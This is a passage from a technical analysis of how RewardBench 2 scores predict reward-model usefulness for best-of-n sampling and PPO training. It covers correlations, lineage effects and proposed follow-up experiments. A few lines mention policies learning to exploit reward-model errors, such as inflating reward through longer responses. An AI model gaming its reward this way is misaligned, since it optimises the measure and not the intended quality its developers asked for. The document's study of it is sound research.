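Such models are useful as a control, because a benchmark that failed to identify them would be worthless. They also raise the correlation, as the one very weak model did in the first section's invented example. For the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues also used for PPO, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result, calculated here from their published figures, is 0.91, but it drops to 0.65 without the three trained on swapped labels. The effect on the full pool should be smaller if such models make up a smaller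 share of the 113.

Someone choosing a reward model today would never consider the bad ones. In the paper's original table of leading models, the ten best reward models, leaving out language models acting as judges, scored between 72.2 and 76.7. A standard formula estimates the correlation within a narrow group like this from the correlation in the full pool:

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

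Here $u$ is the standard deviation of benchmark scores in the group divided by that in the full pool. The formula assumes that the data points scatter evenly around a straight line. The standard deviation for the top ten is about 1.8 points. If the full pool's were 10 points, which is only a guess, the correlation among the top ten would be about 0.30. It would be about 0.41 with 7 points and about 0.21 with 15.

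If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.87 means that for two reward models picked at random from the pool, the one with the higher benchmark score also gives the better result about 84% of the time. With a correlation of 0.30, this falls to about 60%, only a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

The benchmark is therefore useful for narrowing a long list of reward models, but not for choosing between models with similar scores. A model that scores 75 is very likely to pick better responses than one that scores 50, but the difference between 76.5 and 75.8 shouldn't affect the decision.

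A developer can check whether a small lead on RewardBench 2 is real by comparing models' results on individual prompts. The AIMS lab at Stanford University has released these results for 188 models. Suppose two reward models disagree on 200 prompts, and the first is right on 110 and the second on 90. The first then leads by about one percentage point over the whole set, ignoring the domain weights. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 18% of the time.

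Even a real lead on the benchmark might not carry over to a particular product. A developer can test this more directly by repeating the experiment on a small scale. This involves generating 16 responses to each of a few hundred typical prompts, using every reward model on the shortlist to select one response per prompt, and grading the selections. The developer can drop any prompt where all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong, because every reward model would get the same grade on it.

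## PPO training with matched reward models: gains that level off

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their own reward models for PPO training. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which generated the responses in the best-of-16 experiment.

Twelve of the 17 reward models were matched to this policy, or "on-policy" in the paper's terms. A matched reward model starts from a checkpoint in the policy's own post-training branch, and its preference data covers the prompts used in PPO. The other five each failed one of these conditions, and all five produced worse policies than the top nine matched reward models did.

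### How the runs worked

The PPO prompts came from the Tulu preference mix, which all twelve matched reward models had already trained on. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the policy's weights, started at 3 × 10⁻⁷ and fell steadily during training. The KL penalty coefficient β was 0.05. Malik and colleagues based this set-up on *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

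RewardBench 2 averaged the resulting policies' scores on nine tasks from Ai2's Tulu 3 Evaluation Suite. It left out HumanEval because it largely repeats HumanEval+, and DROP because of problems with extracting the answers. For each reward model, it reported the intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy during training) that did best on these tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 trained from the same starting policy on the Tulu mix, averaged 60.3.

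All 17 reward models had the same tokenizer as the policy, because PPO is complicated to implement when the two models split text into tokens differently. This restriction excluded every reward model built on Qwen or Gemma, including QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which scored 76.7 on the benchmark, and Malik and colleagues' own Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct reward model, which scored 73.3. Their 70-billion-parameter Tulu reward model, which scored 72.2, wasn't among the 17 either. The highest score for a matched reward model was 68.5, so the experiment can't show how a matched reward model from the top of the leaderboard would do.

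### Results for the twelve matched reward models

In the table, an epoch is one pass through the preference data. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their values can't be compared with each other.

| Starting checkpoint | Preference mix | Learning rate | Epochs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
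| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | Tulu and Skywork | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 60.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 59.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 58.9 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
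| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels flipped | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The first nine reward models were trained on normal labels. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but all nine policies trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about level with Tulu 3 8B DPO. The best policy was trained with a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine.

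The last three are the controls trained on swapped labels. Malik and colleagues don't say what share of the Tulu pairs they swapped. The reward model that scored 41.4 still did much better than guessing, so many of its training labels may still have been correct.

The results for these three reward models are consistent with their scores. The one that scored 22.1 performs close to chance, and its policy finished within 0.1 points of where it started. The one that scored 41.4 improved its policy by 2.3 points, less than half the gain from any of the first nine. The one that scored 6.1 usually rates wrong responses higher, and its policy lost 16 points. The table gives the best checkpoint, so every other checkpoint tested in that run was at least as bad.

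### What the correlations show

Across all twelve matched reward models, the Pearson correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.87 for best-of-16 sampling. Like the other correlations in this section, it is calculated here from the scores that Malik and colleagues published. The flipped reward models account for nearly all of it:

| Reward models included | Number | Pearson $r$ |
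|---|---|---|
| All matched | 12 | 0.88 |
| Without the one that scored 6.1 | 11 | 0.88 |
| Without the ones that scored 6.1 and 22.1 | 10 | 0.65 |
| Normal labels only | 9 | −0.26 |

The Spearman correlation across all twelve reward models, which uses only their rank order, is 0.44. The three flipped reward models have the three lowest benchmark scores and produced the three worst policies, in the same order. Among the other nine, the benchmark ranking barely predicts the ranking after PPO.

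Nine data points are too few to conclude from the negative correlation that a higher score is harmful. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.79 to 0.49, and leaving out the reward model that scored 55.5 changes the correlation to −0.08.

A straight line fitted to the nine points falls by about 0.2 test points for every ten benchmark points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 0.4. Even at the favourable end of that interval, raising the benchmark score from 50 to 60 would improve the policy by less than half a test point. By contrast, between the reward models that scored 22.1 and 49.8, the policy improves by 2.2 test points for every ten benchmark points.

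The benchmark can therefore identify a reward model that is bad for PPO, but it doesn't rank the good ones. The first claim is less certain than it looks, because every reward model that did badly had trained on flipped labels. Malik and colleagues didn't run PPO with a matched reward model that scored around 40 for an ordinary reason, such as too little training data, and a policy trained with one might also have reached 60.

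Other benchmarks didn't predict the PPO results much better. Malik and colleagues also tested these reward models on the first RewardBench, on both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations, and on RM-Bench, which varies the style and length of the responses. Among the nine models, the correlations between these scores and the PPO results range from −0.44 to 0.12. Even the best-of-16 results, which come from using the reward models to choose responses, have a correlation of −0.11 with the PPO results.

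### How much could be noise?

PPO involves a lot of chance, because the policy samples its responses at random and each update affects its later responses. Researchers usually measure the resulting variation by repeating a run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices. Malik and colleagues give one PPO result per reward model and report no repeated seeds.

Two reward models in the table presumably differ only in their random seed, since both started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and trained on the Tulu mix for one epoch with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Yet the policies trained with them scored 59.5 and 60.3, and this difference of 0.8 points is two-thirds of the range among all nine policies. A single pair gives a poor estimate of the noise, but it suggests that the order of the nine policies could easily change if someone ran the experiment again.

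Noise would explain why the benchmark can't predict how the policies rank, but not why they perform so similarly, since random variation normally spreads results out.

Reporting each run's best checkpoint could bring the runs' scores closer together. Suppose each run has ten checkpoints of equal quality, and test noise gives each checkpoint's average score a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best checkpoint will then look about 0.8 points better than it is. The standard deviation between runs will also shrink from 0.5 to 0.3 points, because the highest of ten scores varies less than a single score.

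A larger effect is possible if some policies get worse late in training. Suppose a policy trained with one reward model reaches a score of 60 and stays there, while a policy trained with another reaches 60 and then falls to 55 as it learns to exploit errors in the reward model. The table would list both as 60, although the first reward model is better for anyone who can't test every checkpoint. Results for the final checkpoints would show whether this happened.

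The choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison with DPO. Malik and colleagues say that their best PPO model outperforms Tulu 3 8B DPO, and the margin is 0.4 points. But that model is the best of nine, each of which is the best checkpoint from its run. The nine models average 60.1, slightly below the DPO model.

### Is the KL penalty holding the policies back?

If the KL penalty kept every policy close to the start, a better reward model would have little room to help. The exact solution to the PPO objective shows how strong the penalty is. For two responses to the same prompt, the best policy has

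$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

With β = 0.05, a lead of one point in reward multiplies the ratio by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The policy would almost never produce the lower-scoring response, even if that response was much more likely at the start. A one-point lead is not unusual, since under the Bradley-Terry model it means only a 73% chance of being the better response. So unless the rewards were on a much smaller scale, the penalty alone is unlikely to have stopped all nine policies at the same level.

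But a PPO run ends long before the policy reaches this theoretical optimum. The learning rate was small and kept falling, so training may have ended after all nine policies had moved a similar distance. Malik and colleagues tried a weaker penalty of β = 0.0325, but they describe this only for the mismatched reward models. Longer runs with a few of the matched models would be a better test. If the policies diverged, the short training had obscured differences between the reward models.

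### A limit set by the policy and the data

Another explanation is that Tulu 3 8B SFT can improve only so much on these tests with these prompts, and that any decent reward model is enough to reach that limit. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, calls this kind of plateau saturation. Training mostly strengthens abilities the model already has, so progress stops once the policy reliably succeeds where it was already capable of succeeding at the start. The guide bases this on how individual training runs progressed and doesn't compare reward models, so it shows only that the mechanism is plausible.

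The DPO result is better evidence because DPO reached almost the same scores as PPO without a separate reward model or new responses from the policy. Both methods used the same starting policy, Tulu data and tests, so the limit probably comes from one of these.

DPO also takes much less compute. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's paper on the model family, reports that training the 8B DPO model took 10 hours on 8 GPUs, or 80 GPU hours. A PPO run took 768 GPU hours, and training the reward model took another 64 per epoch. A developer with this policy and data would have gained almost nothing from the extra compute.

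In other set-ups, a better training signal can still make a clear difference in PPO. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a family of reward models called POLAR and uses them for PPO with several policies. With the seven-billion-parameter version, a Llama 3.1 policy improved by an average of 9.0% over 20 tests. It also did 6.7% better than the same policy trained with WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback, a reward model about ten times as large. POLAR has an unusual advantage, because it compares each response with a reference answer that an ordinary reward model doesn't see.

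### Why a weak benchmark score may not matter on familiar prompts

The tests may also not measure what the higher-scoring reward models do better. The top three matched reward models were trained on both preference mixes and average 67.1 on RewardBench 2, while the six trained only on the Tulu mix with normal labels average 57.4. The policies trained with PPO against these two groups average 60.0 and 60.1 on the tests, respectively.

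As with the Skywork mix alone, the higher benchmark scores come mostly from Focus and Safety. The best reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT on both mixes scores 88.9 on Focus and 89.8 on Safety. However, it scores one point lower on Factuality and more than four points lower on Math than the best one trained on the Tulu mix alone. If the nine tests depend mainly on knowledge and reasoning, there is no reason to expect the additional data to produce better policies.

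This can't explain the reward model that scored 49.8, which is worse at almost everything. Compare it with the first of the two reward models in the table that scored 60.0. Both have the same starting checkpoint and the same preference data:

| | Scored 60.0 | Scored 49.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate and epochs | 3 × 10⁻⁶, one epoch | 2 × 10⁻⁵, three epochs |
| Factuality | 70.3 | 57.3 |
| Math | 62.3 | 51.9 |
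| Best-of-16 result | 53.6 | 48.0 |
| Policy after PPO | 59.5 | 60.2 |

The weaker reward model picked much worse responses in best-of-16 sampling, where it did worse than even one of the flipped reward models, which reached 49.8. But in PPO it was as good as any of the others.

One possible reason is that the PPO prompts were familiar to the reward models. Three passes through the data at a high learning rate can make a reward model memorise its training pairs instead of learning general rules. This would hurt it on the benchmark and in best-of-16 sampling, where the prompts come from elsewhere, but its scores on prompts from the Tulu mix might still be accurate enough to train a policy. The nine reward models could then perform similarly on the PPO prompts despite large differences on new ones.

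Malik and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they could do so fairly easily by holding back a tenth of the Tulu prompts, training new reward models on the rest with the same settings, and running PPO only on the held-back prompts. If the reward model trained for three epochs then produced a worse policy than the others, its familiarity with the prompts had kept its earlier policy from scoring lower. If all the policies still reached about 60, a limit in the policy or the tests would be a more likely explanation.

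PPO also depends on more than a reward model's accuracy, because the spread of the model's scores affects how quickly the policy learns.

### The same pattern in 2024

Malik and colleagues point out that their plateau agrees with the earlier results of Ivison and colleagues, who compared four reward models in PPO training. The two experiments look remarkably similar:

| | Ivison and colleagues | Malik and colleagues |
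|---|---|---|
| Reward models | 4 | 9 matched, with normal labels |
| Benchmark | First RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
| Range of benchmark scores | 61.0 to 79.8 | 49.8 to 68.5 |
| Starting policy | 56.8 | 54.1 |
| DPO | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Policies after PPO | 61.6 to 62.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |

In both cases, reward models almost 19 benchmark points apart produced policies that scored within 1.2 points of each other. The exact match is a coincidence, since the benchmarks, policies and tests all differ. But the earlier result makes it less likely that the plateau is specific to one policy or one benchmark. In the 2024 experiment, all four PPO policies beat DPO, though by less than two points.

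The two studies aren't independent. Four of the RewardBench 2 paper's seven authors also worked on the earlier study, and the later PPO runs reused settings from it. If those settings cause the plateau, for example by ending training too early, it would appear in both studies.

Ivison and colleagues also found that larger reward models raised math results by up to 5% but barely changed other skills. A five-point gain on one of nine tasks raises the average by less than 0.6 points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise in the results of Malik and colleagues. A developer who cares mostly about math should therefore compare the policies' math results before deciding that all decent reward models are equally good.

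## What happens when the reward model comes from another lineage

Five of the 17 reward models in the PPO experiment didn't match the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Three of them started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares the policy's pretrained base but went through Meta's post-training instead of Ai2's. The other two started from the policy's own checkpoint but trained only on the Skywork preference mix, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mix. Malik and colleagues trained all five with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶:

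| Starting checkpoint | Preference mix | Epochs | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 1 | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 1 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 2 | 67.1 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 1 | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
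| *Average of the nine matched reward models with normal labels* | | | 60.6 | 51.9 | 60.1 |

The three Llama-based reward models have the three highest benchmark scores of all 17 and the three best results in best-of-16 sampling, but they helped little in PPO. The policy scored 54.1 before training. Training with these three models raised its score by 0.4 to 2.3 points, while training with the nine matched reward models raised it by 5.4 to 6.6.

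Some of the controls with swapped labels did about as well. One scored 22.1 on the benchmark, slightly worse than guessing, but the policy it produced was only 0.3 points worse than the one from the reward model that scored 72.6. The control that scored 41.4 produced a policy scoring 56.4, as good as the best of the three Llama-based runs.

The Llama-based runs average 4.5 points less than the nine matched ones, and luck is an unlikely explanation. The first two reward models in the table have identical settings and presumably differ only in their random seed, and their policies ended up 1.3 points apart. That is a large difference for noise alone, but it is smaller than the 4.5-point gap. If the starting checkpoint made no difference, the three Llama-based reward models would take the bottom three of the twelve places only once in 220 times.

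The two Skywork-only reward models did better in PPO, with gains of 2.9 and 4.4 points, but they had done poorly in best-of-16 sampling. A developer who ran a small best-of-n test before PPO might therefore have doubted them, and would have seen the Llama-based reward models as the best choice available. Even for the Skywork-only models, a low best-of-16 score would have been an unreliable warning, because the matched reward model with the lowest score, 48.0, produced a policy that scored 60.2.

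### Separating the checkpoint from the data

Malik and colleagues name two causes for the poor results: a reward model that starts from a different checkpoint, and training prompts that differ from the PPO prompts. They consider the checkpoint the stronger of the two. Rearranging their results makes the two easier to compare. Every reward model in this table trained for one epoch at the same learning rate, and the numbers are the scores of the policies after PPO:

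| Preference mix | Reward model started from Tulu 3 8B SFT | Reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 59.5 and 60.3 | 56.4 |
| Tulu and Skywork | 60.4 | 54.5 and 55.8 |
| Skywork | 58.5 | No run |

Only the checkpoint differs within each row. The policy's score drops by about 3.5 points with the Tulu mix and about 5.3 with both mixes. All three Llama-based reward models had trained on the Tulu mix, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain their results.

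Within the first column, only the preference data changes. Moving from the Tulu mix to the Skywork mix lowers the score by about 1.4 points, hardly more than the differences between runs with identical settings. The Skywork-only reward model that trained for two epochs did worse, at 57.0, so the effect is probably real, but two runs aren't enough to estimate its size. The Skywork data itself doesn't seem to be harmful, because the reward model that trained on both mixes produced one of the best policies, so the drop comes from leaving out the Tulu data.

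It is less clear that the prompts are the reason. The Tulu mix is more than three times as large as the Skywork mix, its responses come from different models, its labels come from a different process, and it produces reward models with much better Factuality scores. Any of these could account for a difference of a point or two after PPO.

Two of the matched reward models started from Tulu 3 8B RL, which is two stages of post-training further along than the policy, and the policies trained with them still reached 59.8 and 59.9. A reward model can apparently start from a later checkpoint in the same branch without obviously hurting the policy, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different post-training, does badly as a starting point.

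### The repeat with a weaker KL penalty

A poor result in PPO can come from badly chosen training settings. Malik and colleagues took theirs from earlier work at Ai2 on other models, and settings that suit one reward model may not suit another. They therefore reran PPO with the mismatched reward models, lowering the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.05 to 0.0325. They report that the gap remained but don't give the scores.

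The change tests one specific possibility. A reward model whose scores span a narrow range has less influence relative to the penalty. The best policy under the PPO objective depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$, so lowering β has the same effect on that policy as stretching the scores:

$$\frac{r(x,y)}{0.0325} \approx \frac{1.54 \times r(x,y)}{0.05}$$

If the Llama-based reward models had held the policy back because their scores were about a third too small, the repeat would have fixed the problem. If their scores were only a quarter as large as the Tulu-based models' scores, β would have to fall to 0.0125 to compensate.

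The repeat also tests only a weaker penalty, which helps a policy that moves too little. A policy that learns to exploit errors in its reward model needs a stronger one. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which partly protects their results from this exploitation. It would have to begin almost immediately to produce a result of 54.5.

A plot of KL divergence during training would show which problem, if either, occurred. If the policy stayed near its starting point, that would suggest the reward model's signal was too weak. If it moved as far as the matched policies without improving, that would suggest the signal pointed in the wrong direction.

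### How the correlation depends on the models included

The five mismatched reward models have a large effect on the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result. So do the three controls, in the opposite direction. These correlations are calculated here from the scores that Malik and colleagues published:

| Reward models included | Number | Correlation with PPO result | Correlation with best-of-16 result |
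|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Without the control that scored 6.1 | 16 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Without any of the three controls | 14 | −0.72 | 0.65 |

RewardBench 2 seems to predict PPO results fairly well across all 17 models, mostly because of one run. The control that scored 6.1 on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 38.0, more than 16 points below every other policy, and including it accounts for 84% of the variance in the PPO results. Spearman's correlation across all 17 models is −0.04 for PPO, compared with 0.79 for best-of-16 sampling.

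Without the controls, which no developer would use, the correlation with PPO results becomes strongly negative, while the correlation with best-of-16 results stays positive.

Most of the −0.72 correlation comes from pooling three groups of reward models that differ in both benchmark scores and PPO results, an effect that Makin and Orban de Xivry warn about. Of the 14 models, nine are matched, three are Llama-based and two are Skywork-only. Group membership alone accounts for 92% of the variance in the PPO results, compared with 52% for a straight line through the benchmark scores. Within the groups, the correlation shrinks to −0.24. The −0.72 therefore doesn't mean that a higher benchmark score makes a reward model worse for training.

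The groups line up this way because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the highest benchmark scores of the 8B Llama and Tulu checkpoints that Malik and colleagues tried as starting points for reward models, but it is on a different branch from the Tulu policy. If the policy had been Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same three reward models would have been the matched ones, and the correlation might well have been positive.

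The correlation therefore depends on the mix of models in the experiment. It would rise with more controls and fall with more Llama-based reward models, so a developer could not expect to see either 0.72 or −0.72 again with a different set of reward models.

### Other benchmarks have the same problem

RewardBench 2 isn't unusual in this respect. Malik and colleagues also ran the 17 reward models on three other benchmarks, and the same calculation gives similar results for all of them. PPE stands for Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has one part based on correct answers and one based on human votes:

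| Benchmark | PPO, all 17 | PPO, without controls | Best-of-16, all 17 | Best-of-16, without controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| First RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.78 | −0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.89 | −0.29 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

For every benchmark, the correlation with PPO results is high when the controls are included and negative when they are excluded. None of the benchmarks takes the policy into account, so none can detect a mismatch between the policy and the reward model. The human preference part of PPE has the weakest negative correlation, but it barely distinguishes between the 14 models, which all score between 59.5 and 63.5 on it.

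The first RewardBench and RewardBench 2 give very similar rankings. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the two across the 17 models. Without the controls, the correlation is still 0.90. For these models, the new prompts and four-way format made the test harder without much changing which reward models score highest.

The PPO results make it hard to support the claim in Ai2's June newsletter that RewardBench 2 is "more correlated with both downstream RLHF and inference-time scaling" than the first RewardBench (Ai2, 2025). The older benchmark has the higher correlation across all 17 models. If the controls are excluded, its correlation is the more negative of the two. Neither comparison favours RewardBench 2 in a way that would help someone choose a reward model for training.

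The claim is better supported for best-of-16 sampling. Without the controls, RewardBench 2 has a correlation of 0.65 and the first RewardBench only 0.43. This gap comes mainly from the two Skywork-only reward models. The first RewardBench gives them 88.3 and 87.1, about the same as the Llama-based models, although they picked much worse responses. Skywork's developers selected their preference data to produce high scores on the benchmarks that existed at the time, so it isn't surprising that an older benchmark overrates these models. RewardBench 2 also overrates them, but by less.

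RM-Bench and both parts of PPE correlate more strongly with best-of-16 results than RewardBench 2 does. Overlap may explain some of the difference for the correctness part of PPE, which shares MATH and IFEval with the best-of-16 tests. The human preference part uses conversations from Chatbot Arena, so this overlap doesn't explain its higher correlation. But the comparison covers only 14 related models, and the gap between 0.65 and 0.88 could easily change in another sample. Malik and colleagues caution that such comparisons also depend on which downstream tasks researchers choose. Running the other benchmarks on all 113 reward models from the best-of-n experiment would give a much better comparison.

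### "Highly correlated with downstream performance"

The abstract of the RewardBench 2 paper describes the benchmark as "highly correlated with downstream performance" and then mentions both best-of-n sampling and PPO. That description is fair for best-of-n sampling, but it is true for PPO only if the deliberately damaged reward models are included. A reader who stops at the abstract could therefore easily choose a reward model on the wrong basis.

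Malik and colleagues are more careful in the rest of the paper. They write that the benchmark gives a rough signal of PPO performance for low-scoring reward models, but that PPO results level off among decent ones and the top scorers often don't help the policy improve. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for RLHF.

Calling a high RewardBench 2 score a prerequisite for good PPO results needs some qualification, because a reward model matched to the policy's lineage worked as well in PPO with a score of 49.8 as one with 68.5. Developers can also tell very little from a high score about how a reward model will do in PPO unless they know where the model came from.

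### How far the lineage claim reaches

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for RLHF should come from the same lineage as the policy, or performance can drop significantly. The evidence for this general conclusion comes from three reward models, one policy and one alternative branch. All of the models have eight billion parameters and the same pretrained base.

The three runs show that these reward models were bad for this policy, but not why. Lineage is one explanation, but the Llama-based reward models might also share a weakness that would make them poor for training any policy. They started from the same checkpoint and their training data overlaps, so a flaw in one is likely to appear in all three.

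*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) provides evidence that such flaws matter. Researchers trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each to train the same 7B policy. A higher score on the first RewardBench didn't always lead to a better result on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat. The researchers attribute this mainly to the behaviour of individual reward models, such as how easily a policy can exploit them. With the 7B reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, while response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model. If policies trained with the Llama-based reward models also began writing much longer responses, that would point to an exploitable flaw rather than lineage itself.

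The tokenizer restriction also excludes other families, such as Qwen and Gemma, from the experiment. If using a different branch of the same family lowers performance by four or five points, using a different family might lower it more, but a single comparison isn't enough to infer that.

Results for POLAR, the family of reward models described in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, offer a partial check. For comparison, its developers also ran PPO with five conventional reward models on four policies, including combinations from different families. The table shows how many points each policy gained on average over 20 tests:

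| Policy | InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM2-Reward-20B | Skywork-Reward-8B | Skywork-Reward-27B | WorldPM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The InternLM results fit the lineage claim. Both InternLM reward models did about as well as Skywork-Reward-8B with the InternLM policy, but scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower than it with the other three policies. Shared lineage seems to have helped, even though the policy belongs to a later generation of InternLM models.

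The Skywork columns fit the lineage explanation less well. Their names on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard show that the 8B version comes from Llama 3.1 and the 27B version from Gemma 2. If lineage were decisive, the 8B version should beat the 27B version with the Llama policy. It trailed by 0.2 points instead, a smaller gap than the 0.4 to 0.8 points with the other policies. The 27B version is more than three times as large, which could hide a modest lineage effect but not one of four or five points. WorldPM-72B, the largest of the five reward models, was the best for every policy.

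These results suggest that a reward model from another family can still improve a policy, and that size or general quality can matter more than a family connection. They don't directly contradict Malik and colleagues, because none of the five reward models both comes from a checkpoint in the policy's own branch and has training data that covers the PPO prompts. The table therefore can't show how much a fully matched reward model would have added. All four policies had also finished their developers' post-training, so they had less room to improve than Tulu 3 8B SFT.

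A shared family can even be a disadvantage when the reward doesn't come from preference data. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) scores responses with a second, frozen language model and uses no human or AI preference labels. A scorer from a different family trained the policy better than one from the same family. The paper attributes this to the same-family scorer mostly favoring responses the policy was already likely to produce. The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary reward models, because preference labels give them new information whatever checkpoint they start from.

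### An experiment that could settle it

The most informative next step would be to swap the policies. Researchers could train one reward model from Tulu 3 8B SFT and one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same preference data, then use both to train both policies with PPO:

| | Tulu-based reward model | Llama-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT as the policy | About 60 in the existing runs | About 56 in the existing runs |
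| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the policy | Unknown | Unknown |

If lineage explains the difference, the Llama-based reward model should produce the better policy in the second row. If the Tulu-based one produces the better policy again, the Llama-based reward models are bad for PPO regardless of lineage, and the developers' advice about lineage would need to change. The two checkpoints share a tokenizer, so the practical obstacle that ruled out Qwen doesn't apply. With three random seeds for each unknown cell, the test would take six PPO runs, or about 4,600 GPU hours based on the GPU time that Malik and colleagues report. That is around 8% of what their project used.

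A second swap would test the effect of the PPO prompts. The existing runs compare a Tulu-mix and a Skywork-mix reward model only on Tulu prompts. Running PPO with both on Skywork prompts would show whether a reward model works better on prompts like those it was trained on. If so, the Skywork-mix reward model should do better. If the Tulu-mix reward model still does better, the Tulu data is better for this purpose, perhaps because it is larger or because the reward model learns more about factual accuracy from it.

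To test whether the effects of the reward model's checkpoint and preference data are additive, researchers would also need the run missing from the earlier table, in which the reward model starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trains only on Skywork data. If the effects are additive, the resulting policy should score about 55, since the Llama checkpoint lowers the score by 3.5 points and the Skywork data lowers it by another 1.4. Testing every combination of two policies, two reward model checkpoints, two preference datasets and two sets of PPO prompts would take 16 runs and about 12,300 GPU hours.

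An easier addition would be to test reward models that start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model, the common ancestor of both branches. Malik and colleagues trained some for their benchmark comparisons but used none in the PPO experiment. If one of these worked well with the Tulu policy, the problem would lie in Meta's post-training, and a reward model could start from the base model or the policy's own branch, but not from a different branch.

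### Copying the recipe instead of the checkpoint

According to Malik and colleagues, a developer who needs a reward model for best-of-n sampling can use a high-scoring one from the leaderboard as it is. For PPO, they recommend using the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to train a new one, starting from a checkpoint in the developer's own model lineage. The recipe includes the preference data, the learning rate and the number of epochs.

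Lambert, one of the benchmark's developers, gives the same advice in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*. He says companies that do their own RLHF should adopt the practices and datasets of the leading models, because the reward model has to resemble the policy it will train. Companies that only want to choose among finished responses or filter data can, he says, pick the reward model that scores best in their domain.

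The PPO experiment contains a direct example. The two Llama-based reward models at the top of the table trained on both preference mixes for one epoch, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. One of the matched reward models used exactly the same recipe but started from Tulu 3 8B SFT:

| | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe applied to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (average of two) | 72.4 | 56.1 | 55.2 |
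| Recipe applied to Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Using the same recipe to train a reward model from the policy's own lineage lowers the RewardBench 2 score by more than four points but raises the PPO result by more than five. The extra training takes about 8% as much compute as the PPO run that follows.

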